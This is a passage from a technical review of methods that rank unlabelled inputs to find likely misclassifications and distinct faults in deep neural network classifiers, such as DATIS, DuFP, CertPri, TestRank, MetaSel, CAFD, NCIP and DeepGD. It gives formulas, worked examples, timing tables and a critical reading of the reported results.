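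Retraining the network also changes the results. Weiss and colleagues trained 100 copies of one digit network that differed only by chance. LSA's score for detecting adversarial digits ranged from 88% to 96% across the copies, while DSA's varied by about two percentage points. These experiments measured how well surprise detects altered images, whether or not the network misclassified them, so they don't show how much this instability would harm a ranking meant to find misclassified inputs.

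DSA takes a lot of computation because it compares traces. Ranking 10,000 digits against 60,000 training images can require up to 600 million distance calculations in the first step alone. Weiss and colleagues rewrote the original code and cut the time for this task from 132 seconds to 4 on a desktop computer. Using a random third of the training data kept detection of altered digits within 1% of the level reached with all of it. Faster processing can require more memory, however. Weiss and Tonella calculate that processing 256 digits at once with a layer of 1,600 neurons could take more than 98 gigabytes.

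A faster variant, MDSA, summarises the training traces by their average and by how the neurons vary together. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from a new input's trace to that average, which counts a deviation as small if the training data often vary in that direction. The time per new input no longer depends on the size of the training set. In Weiss and Tonella's tests, a version with a separate summary for each predicted class took 60 seconds on digits, compared with 1,060 for DSA, but ranked worse than DSA on all eight pools.

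All these variants need the training data, which a team that has downloaded a trained model often doesn't have. *DANDI Diffusion as Normative Distribution for Deep Neural Network Input* (2025) calls this requirement the major weakness of surprise adequacy.

### DATIS and the labels of the nearest training inputs

A team that has the training data usually has its true labels too, but surprise adequacy doesn't use them. *Distance-Aware Test Input Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents DATIS, a method built around these labels. If the network classifies an image as a cat but the most similar training images are labelled "dog", the prediction is suspect.

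The program finds the $k$ training inputs nearest to $x$ in feature space, written $N_k(x)$, and gives the nearer ones more weight. The support for class $c$ is the share of the total weight that belongs to neighbours with label $c$. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSel*, give the formula as

$$p^*_c(x) = \frac{\sum_{t \in N_k(x),\; y(t)=c} e^{-\lVert z(x)-z(t)\rVert^2/\tau}}{\sum_{t \in N_k(x)} e^{-\lVert z(x)-z(t)\rVert^2/\tau}}$$

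where $z$ is the feature vector, $y(t)$ is the label of the training input $t$, and $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The score is the support for the best-supported other class divided by the support for the predicted class. (*MetaSel* says in its text that DATIS uses true labels, but calls $y(t)$ a "predicted label" in a note on the formula. The two differ only for training inputs that the network gets wrong.)

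Suppose the network predicts "cat" and the three nearest training inputs are a dog, a cat and another dog, at squared distances of 1, 2 and 3. With $\tau = 1$, their weights are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05. The support is 0.76 for "dog" and 0.24 for "cat", and the score is about 3.1. A score above 1 means that another class has more support than the predicted one.

Nearest-neighbour smoothing can miss a whole group of similar failures because it relies on the network's predictions for the neighbours. DATIS uses the labels of the training data, which do not depend on the network, so it can catch such a group as long as training inputs of the right class lie nearby.

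This condition fails for some confident mistakes because the features come from the network being tested, which computes its output from its late-layer features. A horse that the network confidently classifies as a bird may therefore lie among the training birds in feature space, and their labels will then match the wrong prediction.

The formula also doesn't measure how far an input is from the training data. Adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the score unchanged, because it multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels. If all $k$ neighbours have the predicted class, the score is exactly zero, however far away they are. A typical cat image and a strange image far from all the training data can therefore tie at the bottom of the ranking.

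Li, Xu and colleagues report that DATIS significantly outperformed 15 other methods on eight combinations of network and data. Its code page lists two image datasets (digits and the 100-class CIFAR-100) and two text datasets (questions and film reviews). The reported result is for the complete method, including a second stage that removes inputs likely to reveal the same fault, so it doesn't show how much the ranking contributes by itself. DATIS was still a standard point of comparison two years later, when Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) described it in *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* as one of the most effective methods that use an input's neighbours. They left coverage and surprise adequacy out of their experiments on improving networks because newer methods had repeatedly outperformed both.

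### DuFP: ambiguity plus atypicality

DuFP, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, measures both whether another class fits the input better than the predicted one and how well the predicted class fits at all, which is the information that DATIS cancels out. Both scores come from an estimate of how dense each class's training inputs are around the input in feature space.

The program takes the features from the layer just before the output, scales every vector to length 1 and groups the training inputs by true class. For a pool input with features $z$ it then finds $r_c$, the distance to the $k_c$-th nearest training input of class $c$. A short distance means that the class is dense there:

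$$\hat f(z \mid c) = \frac{\eta}{V_d\, r_c^{\,d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The number of neighbours, $k_c = \eta\, n_c$, is a fixed share $\eta$ of the $n_c$ training inputs in class $c$, which keeps the densities of large and small classes comparable. The default is $\eta = 0.3/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training inputs, so with 50,000 images in ten equal classes the program uses roughly the seventh-nearest training input in each class.

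Let $\hat c$ be the predicted class and $c^*$ its strongest competitor, the other class with the highest estimated probability. The ambiguity score compares the two, taking into account how common each class is in the training data. The atypicality score looks only at the predicted class:

$$s_{\mathrm{amb}} = \frac{n_{c^*}}{n_{\hat c}}\left(\frac{r_{\hat c}}{r_{c^*}}\right)^{d}, \qquad s_{\mathrm{atyp}} = \frac{1}{\hat f(z \mid \hat c)} = \frac{V_d}{\eta}\, r_{\hat c}^{\,d}$$

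When classes are equal in size, ambiguity depends only on the ratio between an input's distances to its predicted class and to the competing class. An input at distances 1 and 3 therefore gets the same score as one at distances 10 and 30, although the second is far from the training data. Atypicality doesn't take the competing class into account, so an input at distance 1 from its predicted class gets the same score whether the competing class is 1 or 50 away.

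Li and colleagues illustrate this with the two-moons dataset, an artificial set of points in two interlocking crescents, one per class. Some test points come from the same crescents, and others are shifted away from them. Ambiguity is high along the boundary between the crescents, so it identifies the failures there. It is low far from the boundary, even where there were no training points, so it misses failures among the shifted points. Atypicality identifies those but is too low for failures near the boundary, where a misclassified point can still be close to training points of its predicted class. The combined score is low only on the crescents themselves. Li and colleagues present the example in pictures and don't count the failures that each score finds.

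To combine the scores, the program takes the logarithm of each and rescales it so that the lowest value in the pool becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then adds them with a weight $\lambda$:

$$s = (1-\lambda)\,\tilde s_{\mathrm{amb}} + \lambda\,\tilde s_{\mathrm{atyp}}$$

The table shows the effect of the weight for the three images from the DSA example. For simplicity, it uses only the nearest neighbour of each class, leaves out the scaling to length 1, and treats the three images as the whole pool.

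| Input | Distance to cats | Distance to dogs | Ambiguity | Atypicality | Sum, $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| R | 4 | 11 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.60 |

DSA ranks the outlier R first. DuFP ranks Q first at its default weight of $\lambda = 0.2$, and R overtakes Q only when $\lambda$ is about 0.5 or more.

The rescaling makes each input's score depend on the other inputs in the pool. A single extremely atypical input compresses the atypicality scores of all the others into a narrower range, so atypicality has less influence on how they rank against each other. The logarithm reduces this effect but does not remove it.

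Li and colleagues tested weights for atypicality from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, along with four values between 0.001 and 0.05. As the weight increased, APFD typically rose at first and then gradually fell, so a mixture usually did better than either score alone. APFD tended to peak at low weights, and they describe ambiguity as the main signal and atypicality as a correction to it.

They chose the default weight of 0.2 using a labelled tenth of the training data and no test labels. For ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the same procedure gave 0.01, so the ranking depends almost entirely on ambiguity. They attribute this to the large number of features and the few training examples per class, which make the density estimates sparse. They recommend choosing the weight again for tasks with many classes or for new kinds of data. One weakness of the procedure is that the networks,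 which came already trained from other sources, had presumably been trained on the inputs in that tenth and would make fewer mistakes on them than on new data.

The other choices mattered less. Varying the constant in the neighbour share from 0.1 to 3 changed APFD by less than 2%. Replacing the nearest-neighbour density with any of four other estimators, including the kernel method that LSA uses, lowered APFD in every setting. With the default choices, DuFP had the highest APFD in 14 of the paper's 18 settings.

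### What the comparisons cost in time

Li and colleagues timed the methods on one server with a graphics processor. The three pools in the table hold 10,000 photographs (CIFAR-10), 26,032 house numbers (SVHN) and 70,000 short texts (DBPedia).

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 0.03 s | 0.06 s | 0.06 s |
| Threshold coverage, total | 4 s | 1 min 3 s | 1 min 21 s |
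| k-multisection coverage, total | 12 min | 3 h 49 min | 1 h 25 min |
| k-multisection coverage, additional | 2 h 6 min | over 100 h | over 10 h |
| LSA, per class | 15 s | 3 min 47 s | 1 h 3 min |
| DSA | 18 min | 9 h 52 min | over 10 h |
| DATIS, ranking stage only | 15 s | 51 s | 25 min |
| DuFP | 11 s | 35 s | 19 min |

These figures make the gap in running time between DeepGini and the other methods look larger than it is in practice. No server could run 70,000 texts through a large language network in 0.06 seconds, so the DeepGini times must exclude the predictions, which every method needs. Weiss and Tonella included prediction time and measured one to three seconds for DeepGini. The DuFP times also include running the whole training set through the network, which a team has to do only once per model. On ImageNet-100, this preparation accounts for most of DuFP's 4 minutes 54 seconds,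 so ranking later pools for the same model would take much less time.

The DSA times come from running it on the activations of all intermediate layers, which takes longer than using one layer. Even so, DSA and the larger coverage measures can take longer than labelling a small set of inputs by hand. DATIS and DuFP took less than half an hour on every pool, which is little compared with the time needed to label a thousand inputs. For these two methods, getting the training data and access to the network's features will usually be a greater obstacle than the running time.

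## Predicting failures with a second model, altered copies or earlier checkpoints

DATIS and DuFP judge an input by the labelled training data around it. Other methods alter the input or the model, or compare the model with earlier versions of itself. Several of them also train a second model to predict when the model under test is wrong. The second model learns from examples of failures, and each example is an input that somebody has already labelled. A method that needs thousands of these examples is of little use to a team that can label only a hundred inputs, unless the team has them from earlier work.

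### Altering the input or the model

PRIMA, which Wang, You and colleagues published in 2021, is based on the assumption that wrong predictions change more easily than right ones. It makes many slightly altered copies of each input and of the model, and runs them. If one photograph keeps its predicted class in 98 of 100 altered runs and another in only 60, then under this assumption the second is more likely to be misclassified. PRIMA records how often the predictions change and how far the probabilities move, and a ranking model learns from labelled inputs which patterns of change go with failures.

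No fixed number of labelled inputs is known to be enough. Zheng, Chen and Jin (2023) point out in *CertPri* that PRIMA's results depend on how many labelled inputs it gets and how balanced they are. For one CIFAR-10 network, they found that PRIMA took about 1,650 seconds per 1,000 photographs, including the time to train its ranking model, compared with 7 seconds for DeepGini.

CertPri, Zheng and colleagues' own method, needs no labelled failures. It estimates how much an input would have to change before the network became more confident in the class it already predicts. Zheng and colleagues argue that a correctly classified input is already near the middle of its class, so raising its probability further takes a large change, while a misclassified input needs only a small one. CertPri therefore ranks the inputs that need the smallest change first.

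Let $p$ be the top probability. CertPri sets a higher target $t$ and divides the gap by $L$, the fastest rate at which the gap changes near the input:

$$t = \min\{\,p\,(1+\log(1+p)),\; 1\,\}, \qquad \text{cost} = \frac{t-p}{L}$$

Two inputs with $p = 0.5$ both have a target of 0.70 and a gap of 0.20. If $L$ is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second, their costs are 0.1 and 0.4, and the first ranks higher. CertPri can therefore separate inputs that every uncertainty baseline would score equally. With $p = 0.99$, the gap is only 0.01 whether the prediction is right or wrong, so only $L$ can separate confident mistakes from confident correct predictions.

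The cost is a lower bound on how far the input must move to reach the target, and Zheng and colleagues call the method "certifiable" because they prove this bound. In practice the program estimates $L$ from 60 random points around the input, so the bound is an estimate too. Even an exact bound would guarantee only the minimum distance the input has to move, not that inputs with a low cost are failures.

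Zheng and colleagues scored each ordering by the same area measure as Byun and colleagues, on which a perfect ordering gets 100.

| Pools | DeepGini | PRIMA | CertPri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, half of them adversarial | 77.9 | 85.1 | 94.4 |
| Images, half of them altered to defeat a ranking method | 53.6 | 56.7 | 88.3 |
| Text | 85.2 | 84.7 | 91.5 |
| Speech | 85.8 | 88.1 | 85.4 |
| Citation network | 84.8 | 65.4 | 84.2 |

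Over all 44 classification pools the averages were 72.9, 76.7 and 90.4, but 24 of those pools belong to the first two rows. The attacks in the second row targeted surprise scores, confidence scores and PRIMA, but not CertPri, so the row does not show how CertPri would fare against an attacker who knew how it worked. On speech and the citation network, CertPri at first scored slightly below DeepGini. Zheng and colleagues then raised its scores to 91.3 and 88.2 by sampling points from a wider region around each input, but a tester without labels would not have known to change that setting.

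PRIMA's advantage over DeepGini also appears mainly on images and adversarial attacks. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues left PRIMA out of their experiments with MetaSel, partly because an earlier comparison had found that DeepGini consistently did better with far less computation.

### Learning from labelled test inputs

Many teams have labelled test inputs from earlier rounds of testing. Li, Li and colleagues, in *TestRank* (2021), use them to learn where the model under test tends to fail:

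1. A separate network, trained without labels, turns every image into a feature vector.
2. A program links each image to its 100 most similar labelled images.
3. A graph neural network, which passes information along these links, learns from the labelled images which surroundings go with failures. It then summarises the surroundings of each unlabelled image.
4. A small network combines this summary with the raw scores from the model under test and outputs a probability of failure. The tester sorts the pool by that probability.

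TestRank, unlike nearest-neighbour smoothing and DATIS, uses whether the model classified the neighbours correctly. It can therefore find a group of similar, confident mistakes, as long as the team has already labelled some of them.

The experiments used 8,000 labelled test images from CIFAR-10, 10,000 from SVHN and 1,500 from STL-10. The CIFAR-10 networks were only 66–70% accurate, so each would have misclassified roughly 2,500 of the 8,000 images. The score was test-relative coverage (TRC), the number of failures found within a budget divided by the most that could have been found within it. This ratio was averaged over budgets up to the total number of failures.

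TestRank beat DeepGini on all nine main networks. The average gain was 7 points on the three networks, one per dataset, whose training data had no deliberate imbalance between classes, and about 14 points on the six whose training data over-represented some classes. In one of these six, Li and colleagues found many of the failures in two classes with too little training data, a pattern that is easy to detect from labelled neighbours. The gain can disappear when the network is accurate and its training data is balanced. On two further SVHN networks, both about 97% accurate, TestRank and DeepGini scored within a point of each other.

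The separate feature network matters too. Replacing it with the front layers of the model under test lowered the score on all six networks tested, by 9.3 points on average. (The paper reports 6.23, which is the same total divided by nine, as if three untested SVHN networks had lost nothing.)

Demir, Betin Can and Surer (2024) give the second model less information, only two numbers per input. To get the first, they train five more networks with the same design as the model under test but different random starting weights, and count how many disagree with the model's prediction. The second is an uncertainty score such as DeepGini. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, combines the two. It still needs labelled inputs on which the model was right and wrong, but it has only three weights to learn, so it should need far fewer of them than TestRank. Training the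 five extra networks takes the most time. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report that training them and the regression took about 130 minutes for a 152-layer CIFAR-100 network.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

Teams often fine-tune a model already trained on a large dataset by continuing its training on a smaller one from their own setting. MetaSel uses the differences between the original and fine-tuned models. If the original model classifies a photograph as a dog and the fine-tuned one classifies it as a cat, the photograph lies in a region where fine-tuning moved the boundary between classes. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues expect more mistakes in such regions.

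For each input, the second model receives the raw scores of both versions, the differences between those scores, whether the predicted classes agree, and a measure of how well the input matches the data each version was trained on. The labelled examples come from existing data: the fine-tuning set, which had between 6,000 and 20,000 inputs in the experiments, and the part of the original model's labelled test set that resembles the new data. One weakness is that the fine-tuned model has already trained on the fine-tuning set, so it probably makes fewer mistakes on those inputs than on new ones.

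Abbasishahkoo and colleagues fine-tuned 68 image classifiers on pictures corrupted by noise, contrast changes and similar effects. Their main comparison tested MetaSel against the best of ten other methods at each budget, using 23 models at medium corruption. MetaSel found more failures in 89 of the 92 comparisons and tied in the other three. Its average gains were 30% at a budget of 1% of the pool, 33% at 3% and 5%, and 28% at 10%.

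These percentages are shares of the remaining gap to a perfect score. If the best competitor has a TRC of 0.80 and MetaSel reaches 0.86, the gain counts as 30%, because 0.06 is 30% of the missing 0.20, but MetaSel would find only 7.5% more failures. The lead is still notable because each comparison is with whichever other method did best. That was the method by Demir and colleagues in 43 comparisons and DATIS in 27. However, the comparison with the uncertainty baselines may not be fair, because they use neither the original model nor any labels. All the shifts between old and new data were artificial corruptions, and a real change of setting, such as a new hospital or camera, may affect the two versions differently.

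### CAFD and the concepts in an image

CAFD learns from the training data of the model under test, which already has labels. The program runs the model on its own training images and marks each prediction as right or wrong. A logistic regression then learns to predict the mistakes from three kinds of information:

- the model's output: the predicted class, the raw scores, the softmax probabilities and DeepGini
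- the share of support that the nearest training inputs give to the predicted class, weighted by distance as in DATIS
- the concept failure ratios of the ten concepts that best match the image.

The ratio is a simple failure rate:

$$\mathrm{CFR}(\text{concept}) = \frac{\text{misclassified training images with the concept}}{\text{all training images with the concept}}$$

Suppose 2,000 training images contain grass and the network misclassifies 40 of them, while 500 contain snow and it misclassifies 60. The ratios are 0.02 for grass and 0.12 for snow. A new photograph of a dog in the snow gets 0.12 for snow, regardless of the class the network predicts or its confidence. Other concepts in the photograph add their own ratios, and the regression combines all ten ratios with the other information.

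To find the concepts, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues use CLIP, a model that places images and phrases in a common feature space, where a picture of snow lies close to the word "snow". Running CLIP on every image in the pool would take too long, so they fit a linear formula that converts the tested network's own features into CLIP's space. Because the concepts then depend on the tested network, the features behind a confident mistake can cause errors in CAFD, as they can in DATIS.

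The tests used one network for each of three image datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They compared CAFD with DeepGini, the margin, the top-probability score, DATIS and RTS, which combines uncertainty with variety. The budgets were 1, 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12% of the pool. The measure was the fault detection rate, which is the number of distinct faults revealed divided by the budget or the total number of faults, whichever is smaller. The faults were estimated by clustering similar failures.

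| Dataset | Budget | CAFD | DeepGini | DATIS | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 22% |
| | 3% | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 2% |
| | 5% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 31% |
| | 3% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 10% |
| | 5% | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 5% |
| ImageNet | 1% | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 21% |
| | 3% | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 21% |
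| | 5% | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 16% |

CAFD had the highest rate in all 18 combinations of dataset and budget. The 18.3% average improvement in the abstract is again the share of the gap between the second-best method and a perfect score that CAFD closes. This measure makes some small leads look large. On CIFAR-10 at the 12% budget, a rise from 0.94 to 0.97 counts as 50%. On average, CAFD's rate is 4.8 percentage points higher than the second-best method's and 7.2 points higher than DeepGini's. With 100 labels on CIFAR-10, CAFD would reveal about 75 faults, DATIS 68 and DeepGini 61. With 300 labels, CAFD's lead over DATIS shrinks to about three faults.

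The results do not show how much of the lead comes from the concepts. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues cite the regression's weights, which were largest for the concept and distance features. But a weight's size also depends on the scale of its feature, so a large weight is weak evidence that the feature improves the ranking.

CAFD needs no new labels, but it needs training images that the network misclassifies. Many networks classify their training data almost perfectly by the end of training, and the few remaining mistakes may not resemble those on new images. The concept ratios can also be based on too few images. If the training set has very few night-time photographs, the ratio for "night" is calculated from only those few, even though the network may be especially likely to fail on such photographs.

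### Disagreement between checkpoints

Engineers often save copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, during training. These checkpoints show how the prediction for an input changed as the network learned. *Prioritizing Test Inputs for DNNs Using Training Dynamics* (2024) presents TDPR, which summarises these changes for each input and trains a ranking model on the summaries. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents NCIP, which has no ranking model and so needs no labelled failures.

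The name refers to neural collapse, a pattern that many classifiers show late in training, when they make almost no mistakes on the training data. The features of each class gather around a single point, and the points for the different classes spread out at equal angles. The last layer has one vector of weights per class, and these vectors spread out in the same way. NCIP uses them to choose the checkpoints:

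1. For each checkpoint, the program measures the cosine of the angle between every two class vectors. The standard deviation of these cosines is the checkpoint's score, and a low score means nearly equal angles.
2. It discards the earliest tenth of the checkpoints and starts with the final one. It then repeatedly adds the checkpoint whose score differs most from those already chosen, until it has 30.
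3. It runs every pool input through all 30 and measures how far the probabilities differ, on average, from the final ones.
4. It puts this average and one minus the final margin on a common scale, adds them, and sorts the pool by the sum.

The difference in step 3 is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. If the final checkpoint gives an input probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and an earlier one gave (0.4, 0.6), the difference is 0.5. An input that received (0.9, 0.1) from every checkpoint has a difference of zero and ranks lower, even though the final checkpoint gives both inputs the same probabilities.

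Liu and colleagues tested two networks on each of seven datasets, five of images and two of text, and compared NCIP with 11 other methods and a random order. On ordinary data, NCIP had the best full ordering for 13 of the 14 networks, by the area measure Zheng and colleagues used. It beat DeepGini by an average of 1.3 points on images and 5.9 on text. Over the first 500 inputs, NCIP came first for nine networks and beat DeepGini by an average of 5.4 points.

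NCIP did less well on adversarial images. The paper describes it as second-best there, but this is true only of the full ordering. Over the first 500 inputs, NCIP averaged 96.2, slightly below DeepGini's 96.4, and four other methods also scored higher. TDPR led on both measures.

The experiments also raise doubts about whether neural collapse explains the gains. Without step 2 or the margin, checkpoint disagreement averaged 88.5 on ordinary data, barely above DeepGini's 88.3. Adding step 2 raised the average to 90.3, so the choice of checkpoints matters. But more than half of this rise came from the two film-review networks, which have only two classes. Two classes have one angle between them, and the standard deviation of a single value is always zero, so every checkpoint gets the same score and step 2 as described gives no basis for choosing between them. The gain on film reviews must come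 from something else, perhaps the epochs that the program happens to pick when all scores tie. For networks with more classes, step 2 selects checkpoints with varied scores, from as early as epoch 11 of 100, rather than only those closest to collapse.

### When the extra evidence is within reach

Apart from PRIMA, these methods rarely take too long to run. After a one-time preparation that includes running the model on 1.28 million training images, CAFD ranked the 50,000 ImageNet photographs in 14 minutes, while DeepGini took under two. NCIP took about six minutes on the slowest network tested, plus two and a half to choose the checkpoints. As with DATIS and DuFP, access is usually a greater obstacle than running time.

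A team that trained its own model has the training set that CAFD needs, although its concept feature so far works only for images. The team can use NCIP only if it saved checkpoints during training. It cannot recover them from the final weights, and a second training run would produce a different model with partly different failures. Fine-tuning is easier because the team controls that stage and can save checkpoints from the start. A team that fine-tunes also has the original model that MetaSel needs, but many published models come without the labelled test set that MetaSel also uses.

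When the team can only query the model through an interface, CertPri requires the least, because it can estimate the rates of change from the model's outputs. In a query-only test on unaltered images, CertPri scored 86.9 and DeepGini 79.8, though CertPri's average may include a steering task to which DeepGini does not apply. The estimates take many extra queries per input, which can become expensive if the provider charges per query.

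TestRank makes sense mainly for teams that test successive versions of a model. True labels remain valid when the model changes, so the team can run the new version on its old labelled inputs, see which ones it gets wrong, and train TestRank on the results. A team that has no labels and can afford 8,000 would find far more failures by labelling from the top of DeepGini's ranking than by labelling a random 8,000 to train TestRank. On the most accurate of the main CIFAR-10 networks, random labelling finds about 30% of the failures that a perfect ordering would find at the same budget, while DeepGini finds about 67%.

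## Finding different faults rather than many similar failures

Similar inputs tend to get similar softmax probabilities, so ranking by uncertainty places them close together. If a network's predictions for night-time photographs are uncertain, dozens of these photographs can end up at the top of the ranking, and the team uses much of its labelling budget on one weakness.

Suppose a team can label 40 photographs from a pool whose failures have ten different causes. An uncertainty ranking finds 20 failures, all of them night-time photographs. Another method finds only 8: three night-time photographs, two with snow, and one each with a reflection, a half-hidden animal and an odd camera angle. The uncertainty ranking has the higher hit rate, 50% against 20%, but the other method reveals five things to fix instead of one. After three or four night-time failures, the developer already knows that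 the training data needs more night-time photographs, so the remaining ones add little.

Zhang and colleagues got a similar result on one film-review classifier. DSA found an average of 123 failures, which fell into only two groups of similar failures. A method that mixes uncertain inputs with random ones found only about 35 failures, but in an average of 7.5 groups.

### Estimating the number of faults

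In ordinary software, a programmer can often point to the faulty line. A network has no such line, so researchers estimate its faults by grouping failures that resemble each other. The procedure that most later papers follow comes from *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, by Aghababaeyan and colleagues:

1. A program runs the network on labelled training and test images and collects every image that the network misclassifies.
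2. VGG-16, a separate image classifier trained on ImageNet, turns each of these images into 512 features. The program adds the true class and the predicted class.
3. UMAP, a method that keeps close neighbours together, compresses the features into fewer dimensions.
4. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, treats each dense region as a cluster. It assigns failures in sparse regions to no cluster, and the program discards them as noise.
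5. Each cluster counts as one fault.

For one CIFAR-10 network with 1,707 test failures, this gave 187 faults. Across six networks, the number of faults ranged from 85 to 187, and the program discarded 3% to 9% of the test failures. So a failure unlike any other never counts as a fault, even if it has its own cause.

The fault detection rate, the measure used for CAFD, has the following formula, where $S$ is the chosen subset, $F_S$ the faults with at least one failure in $S$, and $F$ all the estimated faults:

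$$\mathrm{FDR}(S) = \frac{|F_S|}{\min(|S|,\, |F|)}$$

The denominator is the largest number of faults that a subset of this size could reveal. In the example with ten causes, the 20 night-time failures give a rate of 1/10, or 10%, and the 8 varied failures give 50%.

The rate can fall as the budget grows. On the network with 187 faults, the selection method in *DeepGD* revealed 59 faults with 100 labels and about 107 with 300, but its rate fell from 59% to 57% because the denominator rose from 100 to 187. The rate also gives every fault the same weight, so a cluster of 5 failures counts as much as a cluster of 300.

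### Whether a cluster is a fault

If the failures in a cluster share a cause, training the network on some of them should correct the rest and affect other clusters less. Zhang and colleagues tested this by retraining a network with 85% of the failures in one cluster and measuring its accuracy on the remaining 15%. The accuracy before retraining was zero, since every input in a cluster is a failure.

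| Data | Accuracy on the rest of the cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 67% | 21% |
| Steering angles | 87% | 19% |
| Android apps | 81% | 32% |
| Film reviews | 79% | 16% |

Each row averages only three randomly chosen clusters from one network. Aghababaeyan and colleagues had earlier run the same test on the ten largest clusters of two CIFAR-10 networks, with five repetitions. Average accuracy rose to 67% and 69% on the rest of the cluster, and to 28% and 30% on the other clusters.

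The test doesn't establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that each cluster represents a unique fault. The held-out failures are necessarily the ones most similar to the failures used for retraining. A network that has just learned from some slanted 4s will probably do better on other slanted 4s, whatever caused the original mistakes. The test would also miss a fault that the program had split into two clusters. If retraining on one of those clusters raised accuracy on the other to 70%, the average over all 186 other clusters would rise by less than half a percentage point.

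A better test starts from failures with known causes. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023), Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues used six networks for driving tasks, such as detecting where a driver is looking. They altered images that the networks had handled correctly until the networks failed, for example by adding blur or darkness, or by drawing a mask or sunglasses on the driver's face. This gave 29 pairs of a network and a cause. They then clustered the failures using 99 methods, and counted a cause as found if at least 90% of the images in some cluster had that cause. The table shows five of the best-performing clustering methods.

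| Feature extractor | Dimension reduction | Clustering | Clusters | Causes found, of 29 | Clusters per cause found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | none | k-means | 19 | 17 | 1.1 |
| Xception | UMAP | DBSCAN | 97 | 25 | 3.9 |
| VGG-16 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 174 | 28 | 6.2 |
| ResNet-50 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 179 | 27 | 6.6 |
| ResNet-50 | none | HDBSCAN | 284 | 24 | 11.8 |

The estimated number of faults therefore depends heavily on the tools. Zhang and colleagues use ResNet-50, UMAP and DBSCAN for their image data, and that combination produced 179 clusters here for 29 causes. Some of the splitting may be reasonable, since blurred faces turned left could need different training images from those turned right. K-means came closest to one cluster per cause but missed 12 of the causes.

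Rare causes were harder to find. With VGG-16, UMAP and DBSCAN, the clusters covered every common cause but only 85% of those that accounted for less than 18% of the failures. No combination did well on causes that accounted for less than 5% of the failures.

Extra clusters do little harm to an engineer who wants to understand the failures. In an earlier user study by the same group, five images from a cluster were enough to recognise the cause. Extra clusters matter more when methods are scored, because a method can earn several points for finding the same cause several times.

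### Methods that select for variety

To avoid repeats, a method needs a way to tell whether two unlabelled inputs would reveal different faults. The methods below use the output probabilities, the features, or both.

**MCP** groups inputs by the boundary they lie near, which it identifies from the two most probable classes. It then picks evenly from the groups, so a photograph that could be a cat or a dog doesn't compete for selection with one that could be a truck or a ship. MCP needs only the softmax probabilities and takes no longer than DeepGini. Its weakness is that the groups need not correspond to faults. For example, a network may confuse night-time photographs of many classes, which spreads one fault over many groups.

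In the classification tests by Zhang and colleagues, MCP found an average of 6.3 clusters of failures and DeepGini 6.9. Some of the counts behind these averages cannot be right. In one setting, random choice found an average of 0.25 failures but supposedly 4.25 clusters, and two other settings have identical cluster counts for every method. Without these three settings, DeepGini still leads, by 7.6 to 6.8.

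**ATS** builds its selection step by step. It compares the output probabilities of each remaining input with those of the inputs already selected, and favours inputs that are both uncertain and different from those already selected. These repeated comparisons take a lot of computation, which is one reason Abbasishahkoo and colleagues left ATS out of their tests of CAFD. ATS also cannot distinguish a snowy photograph from a night-time one if the network gives both the same probabilities.

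**DeepGD** looks at the images themselves. It scores a whole subset on two measures, the average DeepGini score and the geometric diversity of the VGG-16 features. If the rows of the matrix $A$ are the feature vectors of the subset, the diversity is

$$\mathrm{GD}(S) = \det(A A^{T})$$

The diversity of a set of images is the squared volume of the shape that their feature vectors span. Two images with feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1, because the vectors span a square of area 1. If the second vector is (0.9, 0.1) instead, the two vectors point in almost the same direction and the diversity is 0.01.

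Nobody could score every possible subset, so DeepGD uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a collection of candidate subsets over many rounds:

1. The program draws 700 random subsets, each as large as the labelling budget.
2. It combines pairs of subsets, joining the most uncertain inputs of one with the most uncertain inputs of the other.
3. In many of the new subsets, it takes the 2% of inputs with the lowest DeepGini scores and replaces the half of them that add least to the diversity with random inputs.
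4. It keeps the subsets that score best on the two measures and repeats steps 2 and 3 for 300 rounds.
5. From the subsets that no other subset beats on both measures, it returns the one closest to the best value reached on each.

The search took between 200 and 850 seconds, compared with about five for DeepGini. The diversity measure also limits how many images a team can select, because it is always zero when a subset has more images than features. To label 1,000 images, a team needs a feature layer with at least 1,000 values.

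**RTS** tries to avoid wasting labels on inputs that are uncertain because they are noise, such as an image with no recognisable object. Labelling these inputs reveals nothing useful about the network. RTS uses the output probabilities to divide the pool into suspicious inputs, probably correct ones and suspected noise. It selects from the groups in that order, using another score based on the probabilities to add variety within each group. However, real failures may end up in the noise group. For example, photographs from a fogged camera may produce the same probabilities as meaningless images, but a team would want to know that the network fails on those photographs.

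After ranking the inputs, DATIS compares the candidates with each other in feature space and drops those likely to reveal the same fault as an input already chosen. Each dropped input is replaced by one with a lower score, which is less likely to be a failure, so this stage helps only if the dropped inputs really were repeats. The comparison also relies on the features of the model under test, which may place failures with different causes close together.

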